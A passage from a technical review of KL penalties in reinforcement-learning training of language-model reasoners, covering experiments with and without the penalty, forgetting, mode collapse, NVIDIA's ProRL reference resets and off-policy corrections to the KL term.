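Removing the penalty added 2.4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.9 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The penalty had eliminated about three quarters of the smaller model's improvement from training and about half of the larger model's.

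Each AIME set has 30 problems, and Wang and colleagues sampled four answers to each. Across both sets and both models, the scores imply 227 correct answers out of 480 without the penalty and 216 with it, a gap that sampling alone could produce. But both models scored higher on all three benchmarks without the penalty, which would be unusual if removing it made no difference. The paper doesn't state β, so its description of the penalty as "overly strong" may apply only to the value it used.

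The same table shows how a KL term can distort conclusions about other parts of a method. When Wang and colleagues removed the multiple instructions, they kept the penalty but compared the result with their full method, which has no penalty. They report a drop of 2.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. The drop is only 0.4 points when compared with the full method with the penalty, so most of the effect they attribute to the instructions comes from the KL term.

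### Recipes that kept the penalty

Other projects from early 2025 kept a KL term and still improved their models. Light-R1 used GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on examples of long reasoning, and reached 74.0% on AIME 2024. Logic-RL trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 logic puzzles, with a reward for correct answers and proper formatting, and reported substantial gains.

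These cases show that such training can succeed with a penalty, but not that the penalty helped, since the model would also be expected to improve without it. Likewise, DAPO's success without a penalty doesn't show that removing it helped. Either conclusion would require a second run that differs only in β, which is missing in both cases.

The direct comparisons agree with the earlier experiments on mathematics, where weaker penalties also gave higher accuracy. All of these experiments rewarded correct answers and mostly measured accuracy on similar problems. A penalty does little to improve that accuracy, though it may affect the variety of a model's answers or its skills outside the training data.

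### What else changed when the penalty went

Removing the KL penalty didn't leave these policies unrestrained. PPO and GRPO still clip each update relative to the policy that generated the samples, and most teams combined β = 0 with other changes that affect stability:

| Work | Comparison of KL terms | Policy updates per batch | Other features of the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | None | 16 | Wider upper clip, length penalty, filtered prompts |
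| Hu and colleagues | In the loss, in the reward, or neither | 1 | PPO with a value network, 64 responses per prompt |
| He and colleagues | β = 0.001 or 0 | 2 in the KL test | Entropy target, filtered prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | With or without | 1 | Training on the best of several instructions |

Several of these features partly replace the KL penalty. DAPO's wider clip, for instance, is meant to preserve entropy. On one batch, it lets a token with 1% probability rise to about 1.28%, compared with 1.2% under the usual limit. DAPO found that this kept the policy's responses more varied.

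Skywork-OR1 adds an entropy bonus with an adaptive coefficient. After each step, a controller raises the coefficient by 0.005 if entropy is below a target of 0.2 and lowers it by the same amount if entropy is above. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target. OpenAI's 2019 controller used the same idea to keep KL near a target. The bonus replaces the entropy part of the KL penalty but doesn't tie the policy to the starting model.

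The replacement also needed tuning. With fixed entropy coefficients between 0.0005 and 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed. At 0.0001, entropy fell towards zero. In another test, changing only the set of mathematics problems made entropy rise steadily instead of falling. Hu and colleagues recommend removing β to have one less setting to tune, but teams that do so may have to tune the entropy coefficient instead.

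Hu and colleagues' training was stable with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, the clearest demonstration that this is possible. However, they took only one policy step on each batch of 8,192 responses, at a learning rate of one millionth. Taking more steps per batch made entropy collapse faster and usually hurt test accuracy in experiments by He and colleagues. Stability without a penalty may therefore depend on using fresh samples. Shah and colleagues' finding that asynchronous runs could become unstable without a penalty also suggests this.

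A policy trained without a KL penalty doesn't necessarily drift without limit. Lambert shows a GRPO run with β = 0 on OLMo-2-7B, an open base model. Over about a million sampled responses, the reward climbed while the KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he considers healthy. The KL was still worth measuring even though it wasn't used in training.

The direct comparisons are harder to interpret because a penalty slows the policy's movement, so after a fixed number of steps the penalized run may simply be behind. More steps or a higher learning rate might close the gap. This objection applies less to the Skywork result, because the policy there was moving back towards the reference, not just advancing slowly.

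The range of coefficients tested is a larger gap. The comparisons show that removing a particular penalty helped, but they contain almost no evidence about values between zero and 0.001. Because the reward's average push on a token can be close to zero, even a coefficient of 0.0001 might matter in a long training run. It might also stop slow drift without hurting accuracy. Finding out would take several runs at each of several values, with the learning rate tuned for each, and few teams have been willing to pay for that.

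The recipes are also less independent than their agreement suggests. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, by Hu and colleagues, for the claim that removing the penalty may improve performance. Mistral AI lists both papers and *DAPO* as the work it built on. Of those three, only *Open-Reasoner-Zero* compared training with and without the penalty.

Software defaults have since made it easier to train with β = 0. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer in TRL originally used DeepSeekMath's coefficient of 0.04, but the developers changed the default to zero during 2025. At that setting, the trainer doesn't load a reference model. Anyone who compares a new method with "GRPO" therefore has to state the coefficient, because a GRPO baseline may or may not include a KL penalty.

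## Drift, forgetting and diversity in runs without a penalty

A policy can improve on its training task while losing older skills or settling on one kind of answer where it used to give several. Experiments mostly show that removing the KL penalty does not make forgetting worse, even though the penalty should in theory limit both problems. The penalty does preserve some diversity, but less than is often assumed.

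### Forgetting at β = 0

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They compared GRPO at β = 0 with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, varying the settings of both to compare models with the same accuracy on the new task. GRPO left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing older skills, most sharply in mathematics.

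To find out what predicts forgetting, they needed hundreds of complete runs, which were practical only with a small network. The network first learned to classify pictures of clothes and, when shown a handwritten digit, to name any digit of the same parity, so 2, 4 or 8 would all be correct for a 6. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. A quadratic curve in the forward KL from the original network, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the forward KL explained 71%.

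A further test supports a causal reading. Among models that get every parity right, the closest to the original network is Dymetman's filtered model, which keeps the network's relative probabilities for the correct digits. Supervised training on labels drawn from that model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of labels mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

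Reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own responses and learns from wrong responses as well as right ones. Either difference from supervised fine-tuning could keep the KL small, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested them separately by adding two methods on the chemistry task. The method that trained only on the policy's own correct responses behaved like GRPO, while the one that contrasted right and wrong responses from other models behaved like supervised fine-tuning. So it was training on the policy's own samples that kept the KL small. Such training can only reweight responses the policy already gives, whereas outside examples can move it arbitrarily far from where it started.

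None of these language-model runs had a penalty, so we can't tell from them what one would have added. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without a penalty. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (the IFEval benchmark), exam questions (MMLU) or Countdown, and measured forgetting as the average drop in performance on the other tasks, on MATH and on two safety tests. GRPO gave similar gains and forgetting with β = 0.05 and β = 0, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval, where the unpenalized runs didn't match the penalized ones.

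In that exception, the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 3.4 points on other tasks after training on IFEval, even with the penalty, while the larger Llama and Qwen models lost 0.2 points at most in the other five cases. A penalty can't help where there is little forgetting to reduce, so it might matter only for tasks where training on the policy's own samples doesn't prevent enough of it. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers caused far more forgetting than either GRPO setting. On MMLU, it raised the same Llama's score by 11.1 points and lowered its score on other tasks by 38.5.

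Chen and colleagues also found a looser link between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. A 1-billion-parameter Llama trained with GRPO on Countdown reached a forward KL of 70.6 from its starting point but lost nothing on other tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen reached only 3.0 in supervised fine-tuning on its own correct MMLU answers, yet it lost 14 points on other tasks. The KL on the new task seems useful for comparing runs on one task, but a team can't assume that a safe limit for one task is safe for another.

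Both teams trained for only one or two passes over their data, so these results are weak evidence about very long runs. In a toy simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting once the new behavior was far enough from the old. Ouyang and colleagues' PPO policies lost many points on reading tests despite a KL penalty, so training on a policy's own samples doesn't always prevent forgetting.

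### Two correct answers of unequal probability

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a policy can lose variety because it optimizes the penalized objective correctly. They divide the formula for the optimal policy at one response by the formula at another. The normalizing total cancels, which leaves

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

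If both responses are correct and earn the same reward, the last term is zero. Their ratio at the optimum is then the reference's ratio, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference solves a problem by a common method X 40% of the time and by a rare method Y 2% of the time, and otherwise fails:

| Policy | X (%) | Y (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 2 | 58 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 63.2 | 3.2 | 33.7 |
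| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 80.2 | 4.0 | 15.7 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 95.2 | 4.8 | below 0.01 |

X stays 20 times as likely as Y, the rare method, in every row. Lowering β removes wrong answers and raising it brings them back, but neither changes this ratio. The forward-KL optimum has the same ratio, so switching to k3 in the loss wouldn't change it either.

When rewards differ even slightly, a small β concentrates the policy much more. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^100, or about 10^43. Such gaps are common with reward models, and a small formatting bonus can create one when the reward comes from a verifier. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized optimum can't collapse, because it gives every response a probability above zero, but in practice sampling will never produce a response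 with a probability of 10^−43.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward. For every response above a quality threshold, their method substitutes

R(z) + β log [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

where z is the good response in the batch that the reference considers most likely. At β = 0.1, method Y would earn an extra 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30, which is exactly enough to make it as likely as X. They report better diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in models that design molecules.

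Subtracting the usual KL penalty from this new reward cancels π_ref(y) and leaves −β log π(y) plus a constant. For good responses, the method therefore replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Its exact optimum would spread probability evenly over every text that passes the check, and most such texts are nonsense followed by the right answer. A policy that starts from a fluent model is unlikely to reach that optimum, but the reference would no longer help keep its correct answers readable.

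### What β = 0 leaves undetermined

Among equally accurate policies, even a tiny penalty favors the one that uses X and Y in the same relative proportions as the reference. Without a penalty, as Dymetman notes, these policies all score equally under the objective, so how often the trained policy uses X and Y depends on the training algorithm.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, even without a penalty, policy gradient training ends at the correct policy closest to its starting point, which would keep X 20 times as likely as Y. But the proof assumes that each update fits the policy fully to its own correct responses. Ordinary training takes small gradient steps, which favor the common method. If each response has its own logit, the exact gradient raises a correct response's logit in proportion to its current probability, so X's lead over Y grows at every step. With very small steps, X is about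 220 times as likely as Y by the time accuracy reaches 99%, and Y's probability has dropped from 2% to 0.4%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes only how fast this happens.

Nearly losing a correct method adds little to the KL. At 99% accuracy, this policy is only 0.03 nats further from the reference than the closest policy with the same accuracy. An unpenalized run can therefore stay near its starting model, as *RL's Razor* found, and still nearly stop using a correct method that the starting model used.

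*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, so that rare successes count for more.

In Dymetman's 27-sequence example, a small β led a restricted model to concentrate on one answer. A second toy problem from Dymetman, with three correct answers, helps explain why by comparing two policies. One is right 93% of the time and keeps the reference's proportions among the correct answers. The other is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The second policy has a KL about 0.78 nats higher and an expected reward 0.05 higher, so it scores higher on the objective whenever β is below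 about 0.064. At β = 0.001, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy offsets 10 nats of divergence.

These arguments concern optima and idealized gradients. *SAGE* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that, in practice, a weaker penalty can raise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, but often destabilizes training or lowers accuracy on a single attempt. This doesn't necessarily contradict the calculation above. A model may need to move far from its reference to find any solution to a hard problem, and pass@k can rise even if the model keeps only one.

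### Penalties under label-free rewards

The case for a penalty should be stronger when nothing checks the answers. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for confidence in its own programs. It tested four measures of confidence, each with β = 0 and with β = 0.005:

- **Self-certainty** measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform.
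- **Token entropy** rewards low entropy in those probabilities.
- **Trajectory entropy** is the average log probability of the tokens the model chose.
- **Probability disparity** is the gap between the two most likely tokens.

The table gives accuracy in percent on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems:

| Reward | Peak, β = 0 | End, β = 0 | Peak, β = 0.005 | End, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
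| Self-certainty | 15.2 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| Token entropy | 16.6 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.3 | 14.2 |
| Probability disparity | 15.0 | 13.3 | 15.9 | 14.1 |

The penalty seems to help a lot with self-certainty, a little with two of the others, and not at all with token entropy. But the penalized self-certainty run ended at step 80 and the unpenalized one at step 200, so part of the 3.7-point difference arises because the penalized run had less time to decline. The smaller differences are within the sampling error of a test with a few hundred problems.

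The effect on response length is also hard to interpret. For the last three rewards, the unpenalized runs ended with almost no entropy and responses of about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit. The penalized runs ended with responses of roughly 1,000 to 1,200 tokens, and the paper credits the penalty with preventing collapse into long responses. However, responses in its main unpenalized runs had also shrunk to between 731 and 1,049 tokens by step 100, so the penalized runs may have stopped before responses grew long.

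On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the same coefficient slowed the rise in confidence and the fall in entropy for all four rewards. It didn't substantially improve final accuracy when the reward was trajectory entropy or probability disparity.

For the trajectory-entropy reward, simple algebra explains why the penalty could only delay the collapse. Treating a response as a single choice, the reward is log π(y), and subtracting a reverse-KL penalty gives

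E[log π] − β E[log (π/π_ref)] = −(1 − β) H(π) + β E[log π_ref]

For any β below 1, lowering the policy's entropy H(π) still increases the objective, and the optimal policy gives the same response every time. A coefficient of 0.005 cancels half a percent of that incentive. Standardizing the rewards changes the threshold, but probably not enough to bring it near 0.005.

With real test cases as the reward and β = 0, the same model kept writing responses of about 5,300 tokens and reached 15.4% at step 100 with no sign of decline, so the lack of a penalty did not cause the collapse.

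Another common label-free method rewards whichever answer wins a majority vote among the policy's own responses. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way on mathematics eventually gave the same final answer to different problems. They excluded the answer tokens from the update, so that training reinforced only the reasoning before them, and replaced the vote with a graded reward. With Qwen2.5-7B, this averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best majority-vote checkpoint and 43.9% for training on the true answers. Their objective keeps a KL term, but they attribute the stability of training to excluding the answer tokens.

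### Readability of the reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to clear reasoning and to reasoning that switches between languages or trails off into fragments. A KL penalty favors output typical of the reference model, but a small penalty is easily outweighed. If the reference model switches language in one solution out of 1,000 and the trained policy does so in half of them, the penalty at β = 0.001 can be as low as 0.003 of reward. If switching raised the success rate by more than about 0.3 percentage points, the policy would then earn more reward overall by continuing to do it.

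Measurements of legibility and language mixing are harder to find than measurements of accuracy. Chen and colleagues and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* both varied β, but neither measured legibility or language mixing. The code study counted words associated with reasoning, which fell from about 12 per response to between 4 and 5 in its unpenalized label-free runs. That count indicates how much a model deliberates, but it doesn't measure whether a person could follow the response.

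## ProRL: a small penalty against a reference that is reset

While many teams were dropping the KL penalty in 2025, NVIDIA kept a very small one and periodically updated the reference model. Its method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), is meant to keep a reasoning model improving well past the point where scores usually level off. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a long run that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a smaller relative of the model behind Skywork-OR1. The run used GRPO and took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 32 GPUs. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. β was 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek-R1's value.

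In response to *DAPO*, NVIDIA argues that the case for dropping the penalty mostly applies to base models. A distilled model already writes coherent chains of reasoning, so penalizing drift from it can steady training and keep responses varied. But Skywork-OR1, which started from the same model family, did better without a penalty, although the one it tested had a coefficient ten times larger and a fixed reference. NVIDIA's finished model also did better without a penalty when Wang and colleagues trained it further.

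*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) provides some independent support for so small a coefficient. It reports that training without the KL term easily collapsed, and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this. The project kept its reference frozen, so a tiny penalty can apparently help without resets. The paper suggests that the effect may be specific to visual-spatial problems.

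### The eight runs

An NVIDIA reset replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. It also clears the optimizer's state, the running averages of past gradients that Adam uses to set the size of its steps. There was no fixed schedule. The team reset when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving, sometimes after a sudden rise in KL. It trained in eight consecutive runs:

| Run | What changed | What happened |
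|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four types of task, 8,000-token limit | Scores rose, then fell near the end |
| 2 | Reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Instruction-following data added | Responses suddenly grew as the model repeated answers |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that don't end properly | Gains leveled off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, two resets | Scores and response lengths rose |
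| 8 | 16,000-token limit, 16 responses per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

Run 2 is the best evidence for resetting. When the team extended run 1 without a reset, scores on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces dropped sharply, but training with the same settings after a reset kept improving. However, the reset both changed the reference and cleared Adam's averages, and clearing the averages alone might have been enough. A run that cleared only the averages would have settled this. The resets in runs 6 and 7 are harder to interpret because the number of responses per prompt also changed.

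NVIDIA also compared ways of preventing entropy collapse, in which the policy becomes too certain too early. Entropy fell quickly with β = 0. A KL penalty with β = 0.0001, DAPO's wider upper clip and an adaptive entropy bonus each slowed the fall, and the final recipe combined the penalty with the wider clip. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty raised accuracy or was still needed with the wider clip.

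Over the whole run, average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The results section gives slightly larger gains in some areas, such as 15.7 in mathematics. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in a box instead of the tags that the prompt asked for. The validation set used to guide the resets also included parts of the final benchmarks, which probably raised the scores a little. All the gains are measured from the starting model, so they are evidence for the recipe as a whole and can't be attributed to the penalty or the resets.

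### k2 or k3, and why the KL can spike

Liu and colleagues write that ProRL used k2 in the loss, the form they recommend, but the formula in *Scaling Up RL* is k3. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers ProRL, also gives the method the same gradient as GRPO, which uses k3 in the loss. K3 is more likely given the published descriptions, but the formula can't completely settle the question because NVIDIA trained with verl, whose k3+ option computes the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2.

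The difference matters for NVIDIA's explanation that resets help because the KL term can come to dominate the loss. At β = 0.0001, this can't be true of most tokens, since k3 reduces the advantage of a token that has become more likely by at most β. But if a token's probability has fallen from 10% under the reference to one in ten million, u is a million. If the policy samples that token, k3 adds about 100 to its advantage, while k2 would add only 0.0014.

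A batch of 4,096 responses contains millions of tokens, so it can include a few events this rare. They would cause spikes in the measured KL and could badly distort an update. A reset would remove the problem immediately by returning every probability ratio to 1. NVIDIA didn't test this explanation, but it fits the spikes that prompted some of the resets.

### What a reset does to the optimum

If training reached the optimum before each reset, every stage would multiply the previous stage's probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), up to normalization. After k stages,

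π_k ∝ π_ref exp(kr/β)

which is the optimum for the original reference with a coefficient of β/k. Ackermann and colleagues derive the same result. In the two-response example with β = 1, the stages go as follows:

| Stages completed | Probability of B | KL to the stage's own reference (nats) | KL to the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
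| 3 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

The KL normally shown on a training chart never exceeds 0.12 nats, and it falls in the last two stages while the policy is still moving away from the original model. Adding up the KL from the first three stages gives only 0.31 nats, while the true total is 1.00. Adding their square roots and squaring the result gives a much closer estimate of 0.91 nats.

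With k3 in the loss, each stage approaches the forward-KL optimum instead, and one stage at β/k only approximates k stages at β. At β = 1, B's optimal probability happens to be the square root of its probability under the reference, so three stages raise it from 0.10 to 0.32, 0.56 and then 0.75. One stage at β = 1/3 would raise it to 0.71.

None of this describes NVIDIA's run very well, because with β = 0.0001 the optimal policy for a single stage is already almost perfectly accurate. Training never gets close to that optimum, so lowering β further would hardly change the direction in which the policy moves. A reset matters at such a small coefficient because it removes the accumulated pull towards earlier behaviour, which drew Skywork-OR1's policy back towards its original reference.

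### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets do more than weaken the penalty, which a smaller β would also do. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts using a small reward model, then scored them with a larger gold reward model. In the runs with resets, the current policy became the new reference every 200 steps. They tuned β separately for each method. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they searched from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets.

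In one pair of runs, β was 0.06 with a fixed reference and 0.3 with resets. By step 1,200 the two runs had earned similar rewards from the smaller reward model, as the β/k formula roughly predicts. But the gold score was clearly higher with resets, and no fixed β matched it on a plot of gold score against KL from the initial model. In another test, the original reference was kept and the coefficient was lowered to β/i in stage i, which gives the same sequence of optima as resetting. This worked better than a constant β but less well than resetting.

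In these results, the gold score at a given KL depended on how the policy got there, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that it didn't depend on β. This is evidence against the idea that a penalty only selects a point on one fixed curve. Ackermann and colleagues think long stages lead the policy to flatter regions of the reward, as their gradient regularization does. In their runs, the size of the gradient and the reward model's error both fell late in each stage, after the reward had leveled off. They also suggest that the new reference keeps the policy near the good region it has just found, which a weaker pull towards the original model can't do.

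The advantage was much less consistent on AlpacaFarm's general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table gives win rates against reference responses in percent:

| Task | Model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
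| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8 | 49.2 |

The AlpacaFarm runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps, and the team stopped them early according to the training win rate. At 200 steps per stage, the runs allowed only a few resets, which may partly explain the weaker results. Longer stages worked better on the summaries but took more computation. Resets changed DPO's win rates on the summaries by less than two points in either direction. This small effect fits the flat-region explanation, since DPO has no separate reward model.

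### Fixed intervals and KL triggers

*DeepSeek-R1* replaced its reference every 400 steps, so R1-Zero's run of 10,400 steps used 26 references. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 responses at a time and used them for 16 steps, so each reference lasted for 25 sets of responses. DeepSeek did this because a policy trained for thousands of steps can move far from its first reference, and it wanted to leave room for exploration while keeping training stable. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but there was no comparison run with a frozen reference.

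Resetting the reference on a schedule is simpler than NVIDIA's approach because nobody has to decide when training is in trouble, but a scheduled reset can come just after the policy has picked up a fault. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows resets either after a fixed number of optimizer steps or when the average KL per token passes a target. OpenAI's 2019 controller would pull the policy back in the second case, whereas this method moves the reference to the policy's new position and measures KL from there.

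Their reference is also the policy that generated the training samples. The software can store the reference's token probabilities when it samples the responses, so only the policy being trained has to stay in GPU memory. In tests with 8,000-token contexts, the best version of their method peaked at 52.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 47.4% for DAPO and 40.6% for GRPO. The methods also differ in their loss functions and clipping, so moving the reference may account for little of the gain.

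*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically refreshes the reference so that the policy changes gradually. Its reward favors shorter reasoning, and a policy that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason. If the reward favored answers with no reasoning, though, resets would only delay that loss, because the policy could move a little further in the same direction at each stage.

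Shah and colleagues, citing earlier work by Bartoldson and colleagues, say that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between asynchronous training runs with and without a penalty. Their own experiments all used the initial model as the reference.

Elastic Reset, an earlier method with a similar name, does almost the opposite. Introduced by Noukhovitch and colleagues in 2023, it periodically moves the policy back to a running average of its own weights, then restarts that average from the initial model. This limits drift, whereas ProRL moves the reference and lets the drift accumulate.

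### What a moving reference stops protecting

The main objection to resets is that the penalty no longer protects the original model's abilities. It instead preserves whatever the policy does at the time of the reset, including any faults. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, freezes its reference to preserve existing abilities, with β = 0.1.

In the earlier example of a problem with two correct methods, training could raise X's lead over Y from 20 times to about 220 times. If a team resets the reference at that point, the penalty pulls towards 220 instead of 20 and would resist any later recovery of Y. Similarly, if the policy has learned to exploit its reward before the reset, the penalty would pull it back towards the exploit. The choice of checkpoint matters because NVIDIA often reset after scores had dropped, and a reference taken from after the drop would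 pull the policy towards the worse checkpoint.

How much protection a reset removes depends mostly on β. At 0.0001, the penalty provided little protection, and the experiments on forgetting found that GRPO usually preserved older skills even without a penalty. NVIDIA's broad mix of tasks probably did more to maintain skills than its penalty, since training rewarded those skills directly. But the reported scores cover the same five areas as the training data, so they can't rule out losses elsewhere. At ReviewGuard's coefficient of 0.1, a frozen reference is a much stronger constraint, so resetting it would remove more protection.

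The objection is also stronger when the reward comes from a reward model, because every reset lets the policy move further from the text on which the reward model is accurate. The Reddit experiments show that resets can still work well, but the 3-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm model did worse with them. A team can manage the risk by continuing to measure KL from the original model even though the penalty no longer uses it. Running the original model on a few hundred responses before each reset takes little compute, and the resulting measurement, together with tests of skills outside the training data, can help the team decide whether to reset the reference at all.

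## DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and TMax: penalties in large off-policy training

The derivations so far mostly assume that the current policy generated the text it trains on. In large runs, the samples are often off-policy, meaning that they came from an older or numerically different copy of the model. This changes what a KL term in the loss does. In response, when training tool-using agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 corrects the term, while GLM-5 and TMax remove it.

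### Why the samples are off-policy

One cause of off-policy training is using each batch for several updates, as in PPO. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model DeepSeek released that December, describes splitting each large batch into smaller pieces and updating the weights after each one. By the last piece, the policy being trained differs from the one that generated the text.

Teams that train agents have a further reason to train asynchronously, since one coding task may end after three commands and another after sixty. *GLM-5* (2026), a paper on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a system that periodically sends new weights to the GPUs that generate text. The new weights sometimes arrive in the middle of a task, so the record of a single task can contain text from several versions of the policy.

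The same weights can give a token different probabilities during generation and training, because generation runs on software built for speed, which rounds numbers differently. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change a discrete choice. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and rounding can change which ones. GLM-5's attention mechanism also makes a discrete choice, selecting 2,048 earlier positions for each token. When the selection routine didn't always return the same positions for the same input, performance dropped drastically after a few steps of reinforcement learning. Switching to a slightly slower deterministic routine solved the problem.

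### What happens to a KL term in the loss

Let π_old, the policy that generated the samples, include any difference in software, and let ρ again be the ratio π/π_old. To estimate the reverse KL from π_old's samples, each token needs the weight ρ:

E_old[ρ k] = Σ π_old (π/π_old) k = Σ π k

GRPO multiplies the advantage by ρ but leaves ρ off the penalty. Zhang and colleagues pointed out the omission in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, and their corrected penalty is

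ρ (u − 1 − log u)

Without the weight, the penalty still pulls towards the reference, because k3 is zero where the two models agree and positive everywhere else, whichever policy generated the token. However, it pulls far too hard on tokens with a huge u (π_ref/π). These are rare in the current policy's own samples, but an older policy may still produce them regularly, and then the average of u has no upper limit.

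Suppose the reference and the sampling policy both give a token a probability of 10%, and later updates have lowered its probability under the current policy. The last two columns show each penalty's multiplier on ∇log π. A negative multiplier pushes the token's probability back up.

| Current probability | u | ρ | Plain k3 | Weighted k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.35 |
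| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | −9 | −0.23 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.01 | −99 | −0.05 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.001 | −999 | −0.007 |

In the last row, the current policy would sample the token once in 10,000 attempts, but the batch contains it once in every ten. Plain k3 therefore applies its enormous multiplier 1,000 times as often as it should. A thousandfold fall in probability between sampling and training would be extreme, but a batch can contain millions of tokens, and a few such cases are enough to distort an update.

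The weighted column is small because differentiation also acts on ρ, which contains π. The product rule gives

ρ [(u − 1 − log u) + (1 − u)] ∇log π = ρ log(π/π_ref) ∇log π

The weight thus also restores the half of the gradient that is missing when k3 is used in the loss, which makes the penalty a true reverse KL at each token. With fresh samples, ρ equals 1 and the result matches Zhang and Ba's k3++.

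This works only if the software differentiates ρ. If the code treats ρ as a constant, the multiplier becomes ρ(1 − u), and the penalty follows the forward KL, though now with the right average. For k2 in the loss, which Liu and colleagues recommend, the code must instead hold ρ constant to get ρ log(π/π_ref), because differentiating ρ would bring back k2's bias. When both penalties are implemented correctly, they produce identical updates.

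Zhang and colleagues' own method uses the sampling policy as the reference, which changes the formulas. For the forward KL, the penalty is ρ − 1 − log ρ. It needs no extra weight because the forward KL is an average over samples from the reference, and the batch consists of those samples. For the reverse KL, the penalty is ρ log ρ − ρ, which is the weighted k3 apart from a constant. The right weight therefore depends on the direction of the KL and the source of the samples.

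Weighting each token by its own ratio leaves some error, because the text before the token also came from the older policy. An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios of all the earlier tokens. If the logarithms of these ratios are independent with a standard deviation of only 0.02, their product after 10,000 tokens typically differs from 1 by a factor of about seven in either direction. Weights that vary this much would add more error through noise than the correction removes, so the per-token ratio is a reasonable compromise.

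### DeepSeek-V3.2's corrected penalty

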